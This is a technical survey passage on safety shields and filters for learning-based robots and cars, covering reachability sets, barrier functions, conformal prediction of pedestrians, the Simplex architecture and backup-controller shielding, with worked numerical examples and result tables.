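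Instead of using V to switch at the last moment, a shield can use it in place of h in a barrier filter, as Schoellig and colleagues note. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a modified value function made for this purpose. The function is allowed to fall while the car is far from danger, but less and less as the car gets closer.

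### Calculating where one action can lead

A filter can also start from the agent's proposed action. It calculates every state the car could reach by the next step under any disturbance, and checks that all of these states lie inside a known safe set.

To do this quickly, the program needs a simple way to describe sets. A popular choice is the zonotope, which is defined by a centre point and a few arrows called generators. A point belongs to the zonotope if we can reach it from the centre by adding each arrow multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. In two dimensions, zonotopes include rectangles and symmetrical hexagons.

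Suppose a robot must stay in the area where x is at most 10 and y is at most 2.2. For the proposed action, the program calculates a zonotope of possible positions with centre (9.5, 2) and generators (0.2, 0) and (0.1, 0.3). The largest possible x is 9.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 9.8, which is allowed. The largest possible y is 2 + 0.3 = 2.3, which exceeds the limit of 2.2, so the action fails the test. The check takes only a few additions, even though the zonotope contains infinitely many positions.

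The filter can use the same numbers to correct the action. If the motion is linear, a different action moves the zonotope's centre but doesn't change its size. The robot is safe if the centre's y is at most 1.9, so the filter must lower it by 0.1. If the robot moves sideways for 0.1 seconds per step, it must reduce its sideways speed by 1 m/s. Choosing the smallest sufficient change is called projection, and the barrier filter's quadratic program is another example.

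Nonlinear motion makes the problem harder. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Kochdumper and colleagues (2023) that expresses the reachable set in terms of the action and then searches for the closest safe action. This search has polynomial constraints and some unknowns that must be whole numbers, so it is no longer an ordinary quadratic program, but the guarantee covers nonlinear systems with bounded disturbances. Kochdumper and colleagues demonstrated the method on two quadrotor tasks, simulated motorway driving and a real F1TENTH car, a small racing car used in research.

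For most ways of describing sets, the computing time grows polynomially with the number of state variables, whereas with a grid it grows exponentially. But the filter still needs a safe set from which the car can always continue safely, and the shapes it uses to represent sets can't fit every region exactly. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that zonotopes are symmetrical. If the agent is near one edge of the set of safe actions, a zonotope centred there must also be small on the other side, so it excludes some safe actions.

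### Proofs about decisions and motion together

Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover to prove the safety of robots modeled as hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. Such a proof also covers the time between decisions.

Suppose the car decides every T seconds whether to accelerate at A or brake at b. Accelerating is safe if the distance to the obstacle is at least the one RSS requires behind a stationary car, with T as the response time:

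d ≥ vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2b).

With v = 15 m/s, A = 3 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and an update interval of T = 0.1 s, the car needs at least 21.0 metres to be allowed to accelerate. At 30 metres it may accelerate, and at 20 metres it must brake. The prover checks that both decisions preserve the condition h ≥ 0. This rule accounts for the update interval, unlike the filter that Borquez tested.

Krasowski and colleagues describe how Fulton and Platzer (2018) used such proofs as a pre-shield for adaptive cruise control. The proven condition becomes a controller monitor, a small program that identifies which actions are safe for the agent in the current state. A second program, the model monitor, compares the car's motion with the model and detects when the proof no longer applies. In 2019, Fulton and Platzer extended the method to several candidate models, with a guarantee that holds if at least one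 of them is correct throughout.

This approach needs no grid for position or speed, but the agent still chooses from a finite list of actions, and someone has to find the condition that every decision preserves. Krasowski and colleagues identify the need for verification expertise as an obstacle to the wider use of provably safe learning.

### Checking that a safe action always exists

Engineers often write a shield as a list of rules, such as "don't turn right if there is something close on the right". But in some states, every action may break at least one rule. In a grid world, the backward computation rules this out. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) developed a way to rule it out for rules about real numbers.

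The property being checked is realizability, which means that for every input the surroundings could produce, the shield has an output that satisfies all the rules. This is stronger than satisfiability, which only requires that the rules can be met in some situation.

Kim and colleagues write the rules in a temporal logic that combines real-valued variables with operators such as "always" and "in the next step". If a rule refers to previous values of variables, the check may never finish. They prove that this cannot happen if the relevant part of the next state is fully determined by the present state and the action, because the rule can then be rewritten without the previous values. This requires deterministic motion, at least for the variables that matter to safety.

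They tested the method on a simulated robot that has to reach a target in an unknown environment. The robot has a lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to obstacles in 23 directions. In each step it turns and then moves. One rule forbids turning right if any lidar reading is below the threshold for its direction. Another limits forward movement to the free distance ahead.

These rules prevented collisions but left some robots moving back and forth without making progress. Kim and colleagues therefore added a rule that forbids repeating a recent action in the same place. To decide what counts as the same, they divided positions and actions into cells, which the collision rules do not use.

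The rule against loops shows why the realizability check is useful. One shield kept up to 100 steps in memory and divided the actions into 30 cells. It found a safe action every time in 500 test episodes, but the check showed that it could run out of them. With the same memory and only 3 action cells, the shield did run out in 336 of the 500 episodes.

For the main experiments, Kim and colleagues used a configuration that had passed the check. Each table entry gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its target, followed by the share that ended in a collision. The "blind" agent is a trained agent without access to its lidar. The last column adds an optimiser that searches for the safe action closest to the agent's choice.

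| Agent | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Closest safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 87% / 3% | 87% / 0% | 90% / 0% | 92% / 0% |
| Partly trained | 77% / 1% | 76% / 0% | 79% / 0% | 80% / 0% |
| Blind | 22% / 78% | 40% / 0% | 47% / 1% | 69% / 1% |

The blind agent benefited most, and choosing the closest safe action made a large difference to it. Its few remaining collisions happened because the lidar measures only in certain directions. The safety rules cover only those measurements, so the robot could hit an obstacle between two beams without invalidating the proof.

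In a second simulation, four agents had to cross an open area while keeping a minimum distance from one another. They had not learned to avoid each other, and without a shield they broke the distance rule in 35–49% of runs. With the shield they never broke it, and their success rate rose from 53–66% to 93–97%.

Kim and colleagues' method is distinctive more for its automatic check, which also covers rules with memory, than for handling continuous states and actions. They describe it as the first shielding approach designed specifically for continuous states and actions, but barrier and Hamilton–Jacobi filters had worked with both for years.

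Applying the check to a car would take more work. The simulated robot carries no speed over from one step to the next, so looking one step ahead is enough. A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 15 m/s has no safe command. The check would therefore reject a rule against collisions, even if the shield would never let the car reach that state. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their check can be too cautious because it includes unreachable states. They also say computing a replacement action doesn't yet work in real time.

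### Masking, replacing or projecting

A continuous shield can correct actions by masking, replacement or projection. Masking is a form of pre-shielding, and the other two are forms of post-shielding. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for any safe one, such as braking or a random safe action, while projection swaps it for the closest safe one.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two tasks, keeping a pendulum upright and making a quadrotor drone hover while restricted to a vertical plane. They used the same safe set for all three methods and trained agents with five learning algorithms, running each algorithm ten times. None of the shielded agents violated the safety requirement, while the unshielded ones still did after training.

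On the drone task, replacement gave the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. With projection, small numerical errors could leave the optimisation problem without a solution. Projection also puts the drone at the edge of what is safe, where few safe actions may remain for the next step. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a barrier function or similar formulation is already available.

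These results depend on how the researchers implemented each method. Their mask could only describe safe actions as a box with the same centre as the full range of actions, which excludes many safe actions. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) tests masks based on zonotopes. The ray mask pulls every action towards the centre of the safe set until the full range fits inside. The generator mask lets the agent choose the multipliers of the zonotope's arrows. In the table, higher returns are better, and replacement uses a random permitted action.

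| Method | Reaching a goal past an obstacle | Drone in a vertical plane | Drone in three dimensions | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Share of actions permitted | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |

Masking and replacement worked about equally well for the drones, but masking was much better on the other two tasks. For the walking robot, the limit was on motor power and did not concern safety. The paper suggests that masking has an advantage when the share of permitted actions is not too small. The walking robot doesn't fit this explanation, since its share was the smallest and masking still had a very large advantage.

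Masking can slow training less than replacement does. For the walking robot, training took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as without a shield, compared with 2.5 times for replacement and 2.7 times for the ray mask. A third mask, which samples directly from the agent's distribution within the permitted set, was about 170 times slower.

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares projection with ray masks for a learning method that uses the simulator's derivatives. The two performed about equally well on a pendulum and a quadrotor, but ray masks did better at managing an energy system. So neither is better in general, and the 2022 ranking probably reflects the masks and tasks it tested as much as the three methods themselves.

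### Learning with a filter in the way

Projection can make it hard for an agent to learn from its mistakes. In the barrier example, the limit was −1.5 m/s². Whether the agent chooses −1 or +3 m/s², the car brakes at 1.5 m/s² and the agent gets the same reward, so it can't tell that −1 was nearly safe and +3 was far off. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing.

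A simple remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes, ideally one that grows with the size of the correction. In the experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, penalties gave the best results for both replacement and projection, and agents trained this way earned more on average than unshielded ones. For grid worlds, Könighofer and colleagues recommend giving the reward to the action that the shield executed instead. In the same experiments, this helped with projection but made replacement worse. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement often executes actions the agent would rarely have chosen, and some learning algorithms can't learn well from such actions.

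Markgraf and colleagues studied whether to treat the filter as part of the surroundings or as part of the agent. If the filter is part of the surroundings, the agent learns its effects from experience. If it is part of the agent, the learning algorithm calculates how a small change in the agent's request would change the corrected action. But when many requests lead to the same corrected action, the calculated change is often zero and learning stalls.

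Markgraf and colleagues tested both arrangements on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and an energy system. For an algorithm that picks a definite action in each state, treating the filter as part of the surroundings often worked better, especially on the more complex tasks. After they added remedies for aliasing to both arrangements, at least one version with the filter inside the agent always did as well or better. For an algorithm that picks actions at random from a learned distribution, the two arrangements were equivalent.

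Putting the filter inside the agent took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The extra time goes into training, when the computer must calculate how each correction depends on the request. On board, both kinds of agent need the same projection at every step.

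## Predicting people and vehicles that move

A shield can keep a car away from a wall using only the wall's position, but for a pedestrian it has to allow for everywhere the pedestrian could be by the time the car has stopped. Allowing for every possible position works on a small grid with slow obstacles, but on a street it can rule out every path the car could take.

### How quickly the possible positions spread

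On a grid, an obstacle that moves at most one cell up, down, left or right per step may be in any of 2n(n + 1) + 1 cells after n steps. That is 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three, which is more than half of the larger grid Jin and colleagues used.

A robot on a grid seldom needs to look far ahead, because it has no momentum and can stop within a single step. If a shield only has to prevent the robot from driving into an obstacle, it needs to check just the five cells the obstacle might occupy next.

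A car at 15 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 3 seconds and 22.5 metres to stop. In 3 seconds, a pedestrian who moves at up to 2 m/s can reach any point within 6 metres. These points form a disc 12 metres across, which is wider than a two-lane road.

Suppose the car needs 22.5 metres to stop and is that far from a person standing beside its path. If it keeps its speed, it reaches the person 1.5 seconds later, when the person could have moved 3 metres. The car may therefore keep its speed only if the person is more than 3 metres from its path. For someone 1 metre from the path, the same calculation limits the car to 5 m/s (18 km/h), even if it brakes without delay. A car that followed this rule would have to drive very slowly along any street with a busy pavement, although hardly anyone there is about to step off the kerb.

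Vehicles are easier to predict at first, because they can't change speed or direction instantly. If another car travels at 15 m/s and can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction, its possible positions after one second form a disc with a radius of 4 metres, centred 15 metres ahead of where it started. But the radius grows with the square of the time, so after three seconds it is 36 metres.

### Limiting the sets with road rules

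*Set-based prediction* makes these sets smaller by assuming that drivers obey traffic rules. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes the procedure, which calculates all the space another car could occupy and then removes whatever breaks the rules. Its example is a road with a no-passing sign. The paper calculates a set that encloses all legal behaviours, because cutting the forbidden areas out of the finished set could leave positions that the car can reach only by overtaking first.

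*SanDRA* (2025) uses such sets to check the decisions of a large language model that drives a car. It predicts the most likely trajectories of other road users to help the car interact with traffic, and uses set-based predictions to ensure safety. The resulting guarantee rules out collisions for all behaviour consistent with the assumed traffic rules and motion models.

Set-based prediction assumes that other drivers obey the law, and this assumption is hard to drop. If an oncoming driver may swerve at any moment, two cars can't safely pass each other on a narrow road. Yet the IEEE standard on foreseeable behaviour includes drivers who break the law. A shield could stop assuming that a driver will follow a rule once the driver has broken it, but by then it may be too late to brake.

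Pedestrians have fewer rules to obey, so researchers look for regularities in recordings of how they move. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) separates recorded movements by type of behaviour before calculating reachable sets from them. According to the paper, this gave smaller sets that were still accurate enough for safety. However, a person can still move outside a set calculated from recordings.

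The sets also have to be computed in time. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) estimates that predicting 3 to 5 seconds ahead is useful only if the calculation finishes within 10 to 100 milliseconds. Offline tools at the time took minutes for nonlinear models with 6 to 12 variables.

Calculating only what the planner needs can save time. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (Das and Ornik, 2026) considers a robot that knows another vehicle's dynamics only approximately. A standard calculation encloses the movements of every model consistent with what the robot knows. Das and Ornik instead ask how far the vehicle can move towards the robot, pick one model that reaches nearly as far in that direction, and calculate the reachable set for that model alone.

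For a small model car and a horizon of 1.65 seconds, the method took 0.154 seconds instead of 0.457. It has to start again for each new direction, so it saves time only for one or two directions per vehicle. In the reported directions, its set fell short of the full one by at most 4.8%, or about 9 centimetres. A robot could add a margin for this, but the result is no longer an over-approximation, which a hard guarantee needs.

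### Planning again before the prediction runs out

A robot can update its predictions during a manoeuvre. Suppose it predicts that a pedestrian will be within 6 metres of their current position in three seconds. One second later, it can see where the pedestrian has gone and predict their position at that same moment, now two seconds away, to within 4 metres. This reduces the area where the pedestrian could be from 113 to 50 square metres.

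If the assumed speed limit is correct, the new disc always lies inside the old one, so a path that was safe stays safe and other paths may become safe. The robot can set off even when the later part of its route is blocked, as long as it always has room to stop.

Re-planning helps a slow robot more than a fast car, because the slow robot can wait longer before it has to decide whether to stop. The car at 15 m/s still has to decide 22.5 metres before it reaches the pedestrian. If it waits for the next plan, 50 milliseconds later, it can no longer stop in time.

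### Predicting what people are likely to do

Most of the positions in a worst-case set are very unlikely, so another option is to predict probabilities. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) uses a model from cognitive science in which people usually choose the actions that serve their goals best, but sometimes choose others. The probability of an action u is proportional to e^(βQ(u)), where Q(u) measures how well the action serves the person's goal and β measures how closely the person follows the model.

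Suppose a driver can stay in lane or change lanes, and staying is worth 2 points more. With β = 1, the probability of a lane change is 12%. If the driver then behaves in ways that are unlikely under the model, the robot lowers its estimate of β. With β = 0.25, the probability of a lane change rises to 38%, and the robot acts more cautiously.

Such a model gives no guarantee by itself. Hu and colleagues point out that purely probabilistic methods can fail when a person does something improbable. The probabilities may also be wrong, since nobody knows the true value of Q for another driver.

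*Conformal prediction* avoids modelling human behaviour and takes its safety margins from recorded errors. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, apply it in four steps:

1. Train a predictor, such as a neural network, on recorded trajectories.
2. Test it on k further recordings and measure how far each prediction was from the person's actual position.
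3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and select the one at position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the permitted probability of failure.
4. Draw a circle with this radius around each new prediction and plan a path that avoids the circles.

With 99 recordings and δ = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 metres, a new person will be within 0.8 metres of the predicted position with at least 95% probability. This holds for any predictor, because a bad one produces larger circles around its predictions.

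The calculation covers one person at one moment. To cover a trip of T steps, Lindemann and colleagues divide δ by T. For 20 steps, each prediction may then fail with a probability of only 0.25%, and a finite radius requires at least 399 recordings instead of 99. The circles also grow with time as the predictions get worse, and they may leave the planner with no path. Lindemann and colleagues therefore re-plan at every step.

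This probabilistic guarantee assumes that new people move like those in the recordings and that the robot does not change how they move. Lindemann and colleagues, who demonstrated the method at a simulated intersection full of pedestrians, consider the second assumption approximately true for a car that drives conservatively. The 95% is an average over all situations, so predictions could fail much more often in a rare one, such as a crowd leaving a stadium.

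### When the robot changes what people do

A robot that heads for a gap between two people may make one of them stop. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that people move differently when the robot's plan changes, which breaks a guarantee based on fixed recordings. Its method simulates people's responses to each plan, recalculates the margins, and then refines the plan. The guarantee then depends on how accurately the simulation predicts those responses.

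Adaptive conformal prediction instead adjusts the margins during operation, widening them after bad predictions and narrowing them after good ones. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on a four-legged robot. A planner proposes a path, and a separate program checks that the path stays outside everyone's margin. If the path fails, the program checks alternatives, such as slowing down or turning while braking, and brakes if none passes. *CoCoNav* doesn't impose the margins on the planner as hard limits, because large margins can leave it without a solution.

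Their theorem limits how often the robot gets closer to a person than the required clearance. The share of time steps in which this happens is at most the sum of

- the chosen failure rate δ,
- the share of steps in which the robot loses track of a person,
- the share in which no available action passes the check, and
- a term that shrinks as the run gets longer.

The last term shrinks very slowly. With its scaling constant set to 1, it is 23 percentage points after 1,000 steps and still 11 after a million. The guarantee also covers only a long-run average, so with δ = 5% the robot could be too close to people for three minutes in a row and still meet it by keeping its distance for the rest of the hour. Protecting each pedestrian requires a different kind of guarantee.

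Adaptive margins can still be very useful as information for a learning agent. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent these margins during training and penalised it for intruding on people's predicted space. The agent completed 96.93% of its simulated trips and had less than a third as many collisions as the best earlier methods. It also coped better when people walked at different speeds, followed different rules or moved in groups.

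*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) replaces circular margins with ellipses because prediction errors can be larger in some directions than in others. An ellipse can cover the likely errors while blocking less space than a circle.

### The freezing robot problem

In a dense crowd, cautious predictions of where people will move can leave a robot with no path that counts as safe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary detours, although a person in its place would get through. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this the freezing robot problem.

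In a room with 0.8 people per square metre, each able to move at 2 m/s, an average of ten people could reach any given point within one second. Worst-case prediction therefore leaves almost no free space even one second ahead.

Trautman argues that predicting each person more accurately can't solve the problem. If several people walk shoulder to shoulder towards a robot, it finds no gap even if it can predict exactly where each of them would go in its absence, because a gap would open only when they made room for the robot. In one run, a robot trying to get out of people's way hit a wall. Re-planning with smaller uncertainty fails for the same reason.

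Trautman's solution predicts the movements of the robot and the people together. The model assigns probabilities to combinations of paths for everyone, including the robot, and gives a low probability to those in which people or the robot come too close to one another. The robot then follows its own path from a likely combination. In effect, this relies on people stepping aside a little, as they do for each other.

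*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), the journal version of this work, reports 488 test runs in a university cafeteria at peak hours. At densities near 0.8 people per square metre, a robot that expected people to cooperate with it did about as well as one steered by a human operator. A planner that predicted people's movements but expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one. A planner that only reacted to people's current positions was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

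These results show that being more cautious about each person doesn't necessarily make a robot safer in a crowd. But the evidence is statistical, and the results depend on pedestrians cooperating. In the platoon of Brorholt and colleagues, each car could rely on the one behind because that car also had a shield. A robot can't rely on pedestrians in the same way, because they can't be fitted with shields and may be looking at their phones.

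In *Learning When to Adapt* (2026), the robot estimates from people's recent movements how strongly they react to it. It starts with a fixed, cautious policy, and a learned correction adjusts its behaviour according to the estimate. According to the paper, standard conformal guarantees do not automatically hold when people's behaviour changes in arbitrary ways.

A robot can also avoid places where it is likely to freeze. *Frozone* (2020) identifies pedestrians who could soon block the robot, marks the area around them as a potential freezing zone, and steers the robot away in advance. This doesn't require pedestrians to cooperate, but it can't help much when the only way to the exit is through the crowd.

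### Planning with the shield in mind

A robot can also keep a worst-case shield and use probabilities to avoid triggering it. Hu and colleagues do this for a car trying to overtake another on a motorway. Their shield allows for anything the other driver may physically do, and it takes over when the car's next action could make a collision unavoidable. An ordinary planner doesn't account for the shield, so it keeps choosing efficient routes that end in emergency manoeuvres.

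The planner in SHARP includes the shield's interventions in its forecasts. If the driver ahead might drift into the overtaking lane, the planner calculates the probability of this and the penalty for the resulting emergency manoeuvre. It may then keep the car behind until the driver's intention is clear. In one test, the car waited until the other driver had moved to the right-hand lane, then overtook on the left without the shield intervening.

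Hu and colleagues tested the method on overtaking and on an intersection, using 50 recorded human trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset for each. The driving cost was on average at least 16% lower than with a planner that used the same shield and predictions but did not anticipate the shield's interventions. Planning took 60 milliseconds on average, within the 200-millisecond time step.

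The planner assumes that the other driver does not react to the robot. The main tests fit this assumption because they used recorded drivers, who can't react. Hu and colleagues also ran 50 simulations with a driver who did react, and their planner still did better than the alternatives. The unexpected reactions lowered the estimated β, which made the planner more careful.

The hard guarantee comes from the shield, so it does not depend on the planner's probabilities. But Hu and colleagues calculated the shield with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability for only two vehicles, using four variables, which is about the limit of the method. They also assume that the robot observes the other vehicle exactly, and they say handling several people in real time will require faster methods.

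### Recomputing the shield as obstacles change

With two vehicles, one shield is enough because the safety requirement depends only on their positions relative to each other and the road. When many obstacles come and go, the requirement itself changes. The dynamic shields of Corsi and colleagues can adapt to such changes by combining shields prepared in advance for single grid cells, but an update can take a few seconds.

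In the simulation, the robot at top speed would travel from the centre of its field of view to the edge in 2.5 seconds. An obstacle approaching at the same speed could therefore come into view and reach the robot before the program finished a slow update.

The robot sometimes has to keep using its previous shield, which is valid only if no obstacle has moved, so a faster computer would not be enough to extend the method to moving obstacles. The program also cannot simply mark every cell that a moving obstacle might reach, because with no time limit that may be the whole grid.

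*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes shields that account for moving people. The shields are built during operation from adaptive conformal regions, which cover people's predicted positions for a limited time. The shields therefore depend on the statistical accuracy of the predictions.

### A robot arm and a moving hazard

In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) measured how well a safety filter works when an obstacle moves. The filter protects objects near a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a neural network that turns camera images and everyday-language instructions, such as putting a sugar cube in a cup, into movements. The arm may complete its task but knock over a glass with its forearm.

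The filter represents the gripper, wrist and forearm as five ellipsoids and the object to avoid, called the hazard, as another. A control barrier function for each part of the arm limits how quickly that part may approach the hazard. The filter finds the hazard with a camera at the start, then tracks it, updating its position every five control steps.

The simulated benchmark has six conditions with 624 runs each, and moving hazards travel at 50 mm/s. A run counts as a collision if the hazard is ever more than 1 mm from where it should be. A safe completion is a run in which the arm finishes its task without a collision.

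| Movement of the hazard | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Safe completions without filter | Safe completions with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 21.2% | 14.7% | 52.4% |
| Circle with a radius of 25 mm | 78.9% | 33.7% | 18.6% | 48.7% |
| Back and forth over 300 mm | 59.6% | 36.5% | 37.2% | 51.9% |
| One way, 50 mm | 72.8% | 25.3% | 23.9% | 44.1% |
| One way, 150 mm | 53.0% | 24.5% | 39.6% | 49.0% |
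| One way, 300 mm | 46.0% | 22.4% | 42.2% | 56.4% |

On average, the filter reduced the collision rate from 65.62% to 27.27% and raised the safe completion rate from 29.35% to 50.43%. The strict definition of a collision explains part of the remaining failures. If only runs in which the arm touched the hazard count as collisions, the rate fell from 53.85% to 13.17%.

With the filter, collisions were most common when the hazard circled or moved back and forth. Such a hazard can return towards an arm that has already moved past it. A hazard that moves away in one direction often clears the arm's path, which probably explains why the unfiltered arm hit it less often than a stationary hazard.

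Agarwal and Raghunathan also tested the filter on a real arm, with a person moving the hazard by hand. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without. The difference in contacts is large, but 16 runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

The usual proof for a barrier filter assumes that the hazard is stationary, measurements are exact, corrections are continuous, and the filter can always find a permitted command. None of these conditions holds here, so Agarwal and Raghunathan present the reduction in collisions as an experimental result rather than a guarantee.

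The most direct problem is that the filter has no term for the hazard's velocity. Suppose the arm and the hazard approach each other along a line, a distance h apart. With α = 10 per second, the filter lets the arm approach at up to 10h per second, so at 5 mm it may still move at 50 mm/s. If the hazard is also approaching at 50 mm/s, the gap closes at 100 mm/s, twice the filter's limit. An arm that always moved forward as fast as the filter allowed would start to retreat only after contact, and would match the hazard's speed only once they overlapped by 5 mm.

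Adding the hazard's velocity to the condition would make the arm stop 5 millimetres away and retreat if the hazard came closer. The filter would then need a reliable estimate of that velocity.

The filter also uses an old hazard position between updates. At 20 control steps a second and one update every five steps, the hazard can move 12.5 millimetres in the quarter of a second before the next update. In the tests, updating at every step gave about the same collision rate as updating every 20 steps, and the rate rose clearly only with intervals of 40 steps or more.

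Better tracking would not have prevented most of the remaining collisions. When the hazard moved 300 millimetres, the arm collided in 30.29% of runs if the filter never updated the hazard's position and in 22.44% if it tracked the hazard. When the simulator gave the filter the hazard's exact shape and true movement, the arm still collided in 18.43% of runs.

Finally, the five barrier conditions can conflict, so that no command is permitted. The filter then records the event and carries out the policy's original command, which leaves the arm unprotected when it may be close to the hazard. Agarwal and Raghunathan suggest adding a safe fallback, along with a velocity term and limits on measurement error.

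These gaps would matter much more around people. A person moving at 2 m/s is 40 times as fast as the hazards in the benchmark and covers half a metre between updates. In the example with the approaching hazard, the overlap would grow from 5 millimetres to 20 centimetres.

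## Keeping a backup plan, and what happens when the model is wrong

A shield with a backup plan allows an action only if a backup controller, a simple manoeuvre such as braking to a stop, would still work afterwards. The shield therefore always has a safe command available, unlike the robot-arm filter of Agarwal and Raghunathan, which can run out of them.

Checking only the state the robot is about to enter also avoids most of the computation needed to find the winning region, which covers every state the robot could ever be in.

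### Checking one manoeuvre at a time

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, describes a shield that needs a model of the robot, a backup controller and a set of states in which the backup keeps the robot safe for ever. For a car among fixed obstacles, these could be the states in which it is parked. At each step, the shield does the following:

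1. It predicts the state that the agent's action leads to.
2. It simulates the backup from that state for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches a permanently safe state without passing through an unsafe one, the shield allows the action.
4. Otherwise, the robot carries out the backup's action instead.

A state that passes this test is called recoverable. The proof of safety is by induction and assumes the robot starts in a recoverable state. If the shield allows the agent's action, the next state is recoverable because the shield has just checked it. If the shield blocks the action, the robot takes one step along a backup path that ends safely, and the next state is recoverable because the rest of that path still ends safely. The robot therefore never reaches an unsafe state. This is a hard guarantee if the robot moves exactly as the model predicts and knows the obstacles' positions.

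The computing time per step is proportional to N, whereas the size of a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. However, the shield can use only the escapes its backup can perform. For the cart and the wall, braking is the best possible response, so the recoverable states are the same as the winning region. But if a car's backup can only brake, the shield will stop the car in front of obstacles it could have steered around.

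Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move to the right while balancing a pole. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy was safe without the shield, which only reduced the distance travelled. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy almost never stayed safe, while the shielded one always did. A shield with N = 0 was also safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could never leave the region where the backup balances the pole. The proof doesn't strictly cover this test, because Bastani calculated that region from an approximation of the cart's motion.

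### The Simplex architecture

The idea of a trusted backup is older than learned controllers. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents Simplex, a design that lets factories replace control software while the plant is running. The standard protection against failures was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. This made upgrades difficult, because the old program would outvote a new one installed on a minority of the computers, while a bug in a new program installed on the majority could bring down the plant.

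In Simplex, a new program controls the physical system only while the system stays within safe limits, and a simple, trusted program can take over at any time. The two programs don't have to give the same commands, as long as both meet the safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare the trusted program to an oxygen mask, which keeps airline passengers alive without doing everything a pressurised cabin does. In their demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members inserted bugs into its control software.

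Crenshaw's doctoral thesis (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, still uses Simplex as the basis for protecting systems with learned components during operation.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) applied the Simplex architecture to a neural network that balances a real pendulum on a rotating arm. The network and the trusted backup controller run on the same chip but in isolated virtual machines, so a crash or cyberattack on the network's side can't disable the backup.

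Nesti and colleagues calculated a region from which the trusted controller can recover the pendulum. Their instability index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of this region. The trusted controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between controllers. It also takes over if the network's command is late. In 10,000 measurements, the network's commands took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds to arrive, just within the 4 milliseconds available.

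Nesti and colleagues' monitor checks the pendulum's current state instead of predicting the next one. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction, because a single bad command could make the pendulum unrecoverable before the next check. They left it out to save computing time and because their safe region was a cautious estimate, and they never saw such a failure.

### When the backup is too timid

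A backup that only stops the robot can keep it from ever finishing its task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) measures the return lost to backup actions as recovery regret. In each state where the shield intervenes, the loss is the difference between the best return the agent could achieve and the best it could still achieve after one backup action. Recovery regret is the average of this loss over the states the agent visits.

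Their dynamic shield uses the same recoverability test to decide when to intervene, but plans a recovery that also serves the task. It searches for a sequence of actions that passes only through recoverable states, preferring sequences with a higher total of reward over the next few steps and the agent's estimate of the reward that can follow. If the search fails, the shield uses the ordinary backup, so the induction still holds.

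Planning more steps ahead reduces the regret. Banerjee and colleagues prove that a thorough enough planner keeps the regret within a bound proportional to γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor and n is the number of steps planned. With γ = 0.9, γⁿ is 0.59 for five steps and 0.12 for twenty.

In simulated tests, the shield used a horizon of five steps. In the hardest tasks, the goal lies inside one or two rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. The table shows the results for an agent that can accelerate in any direction.

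| Task | Interventions per episode, ordinary backup | Interventions, planned recovery | Return, ordinary backup | Return, planned recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| One rotating wall | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
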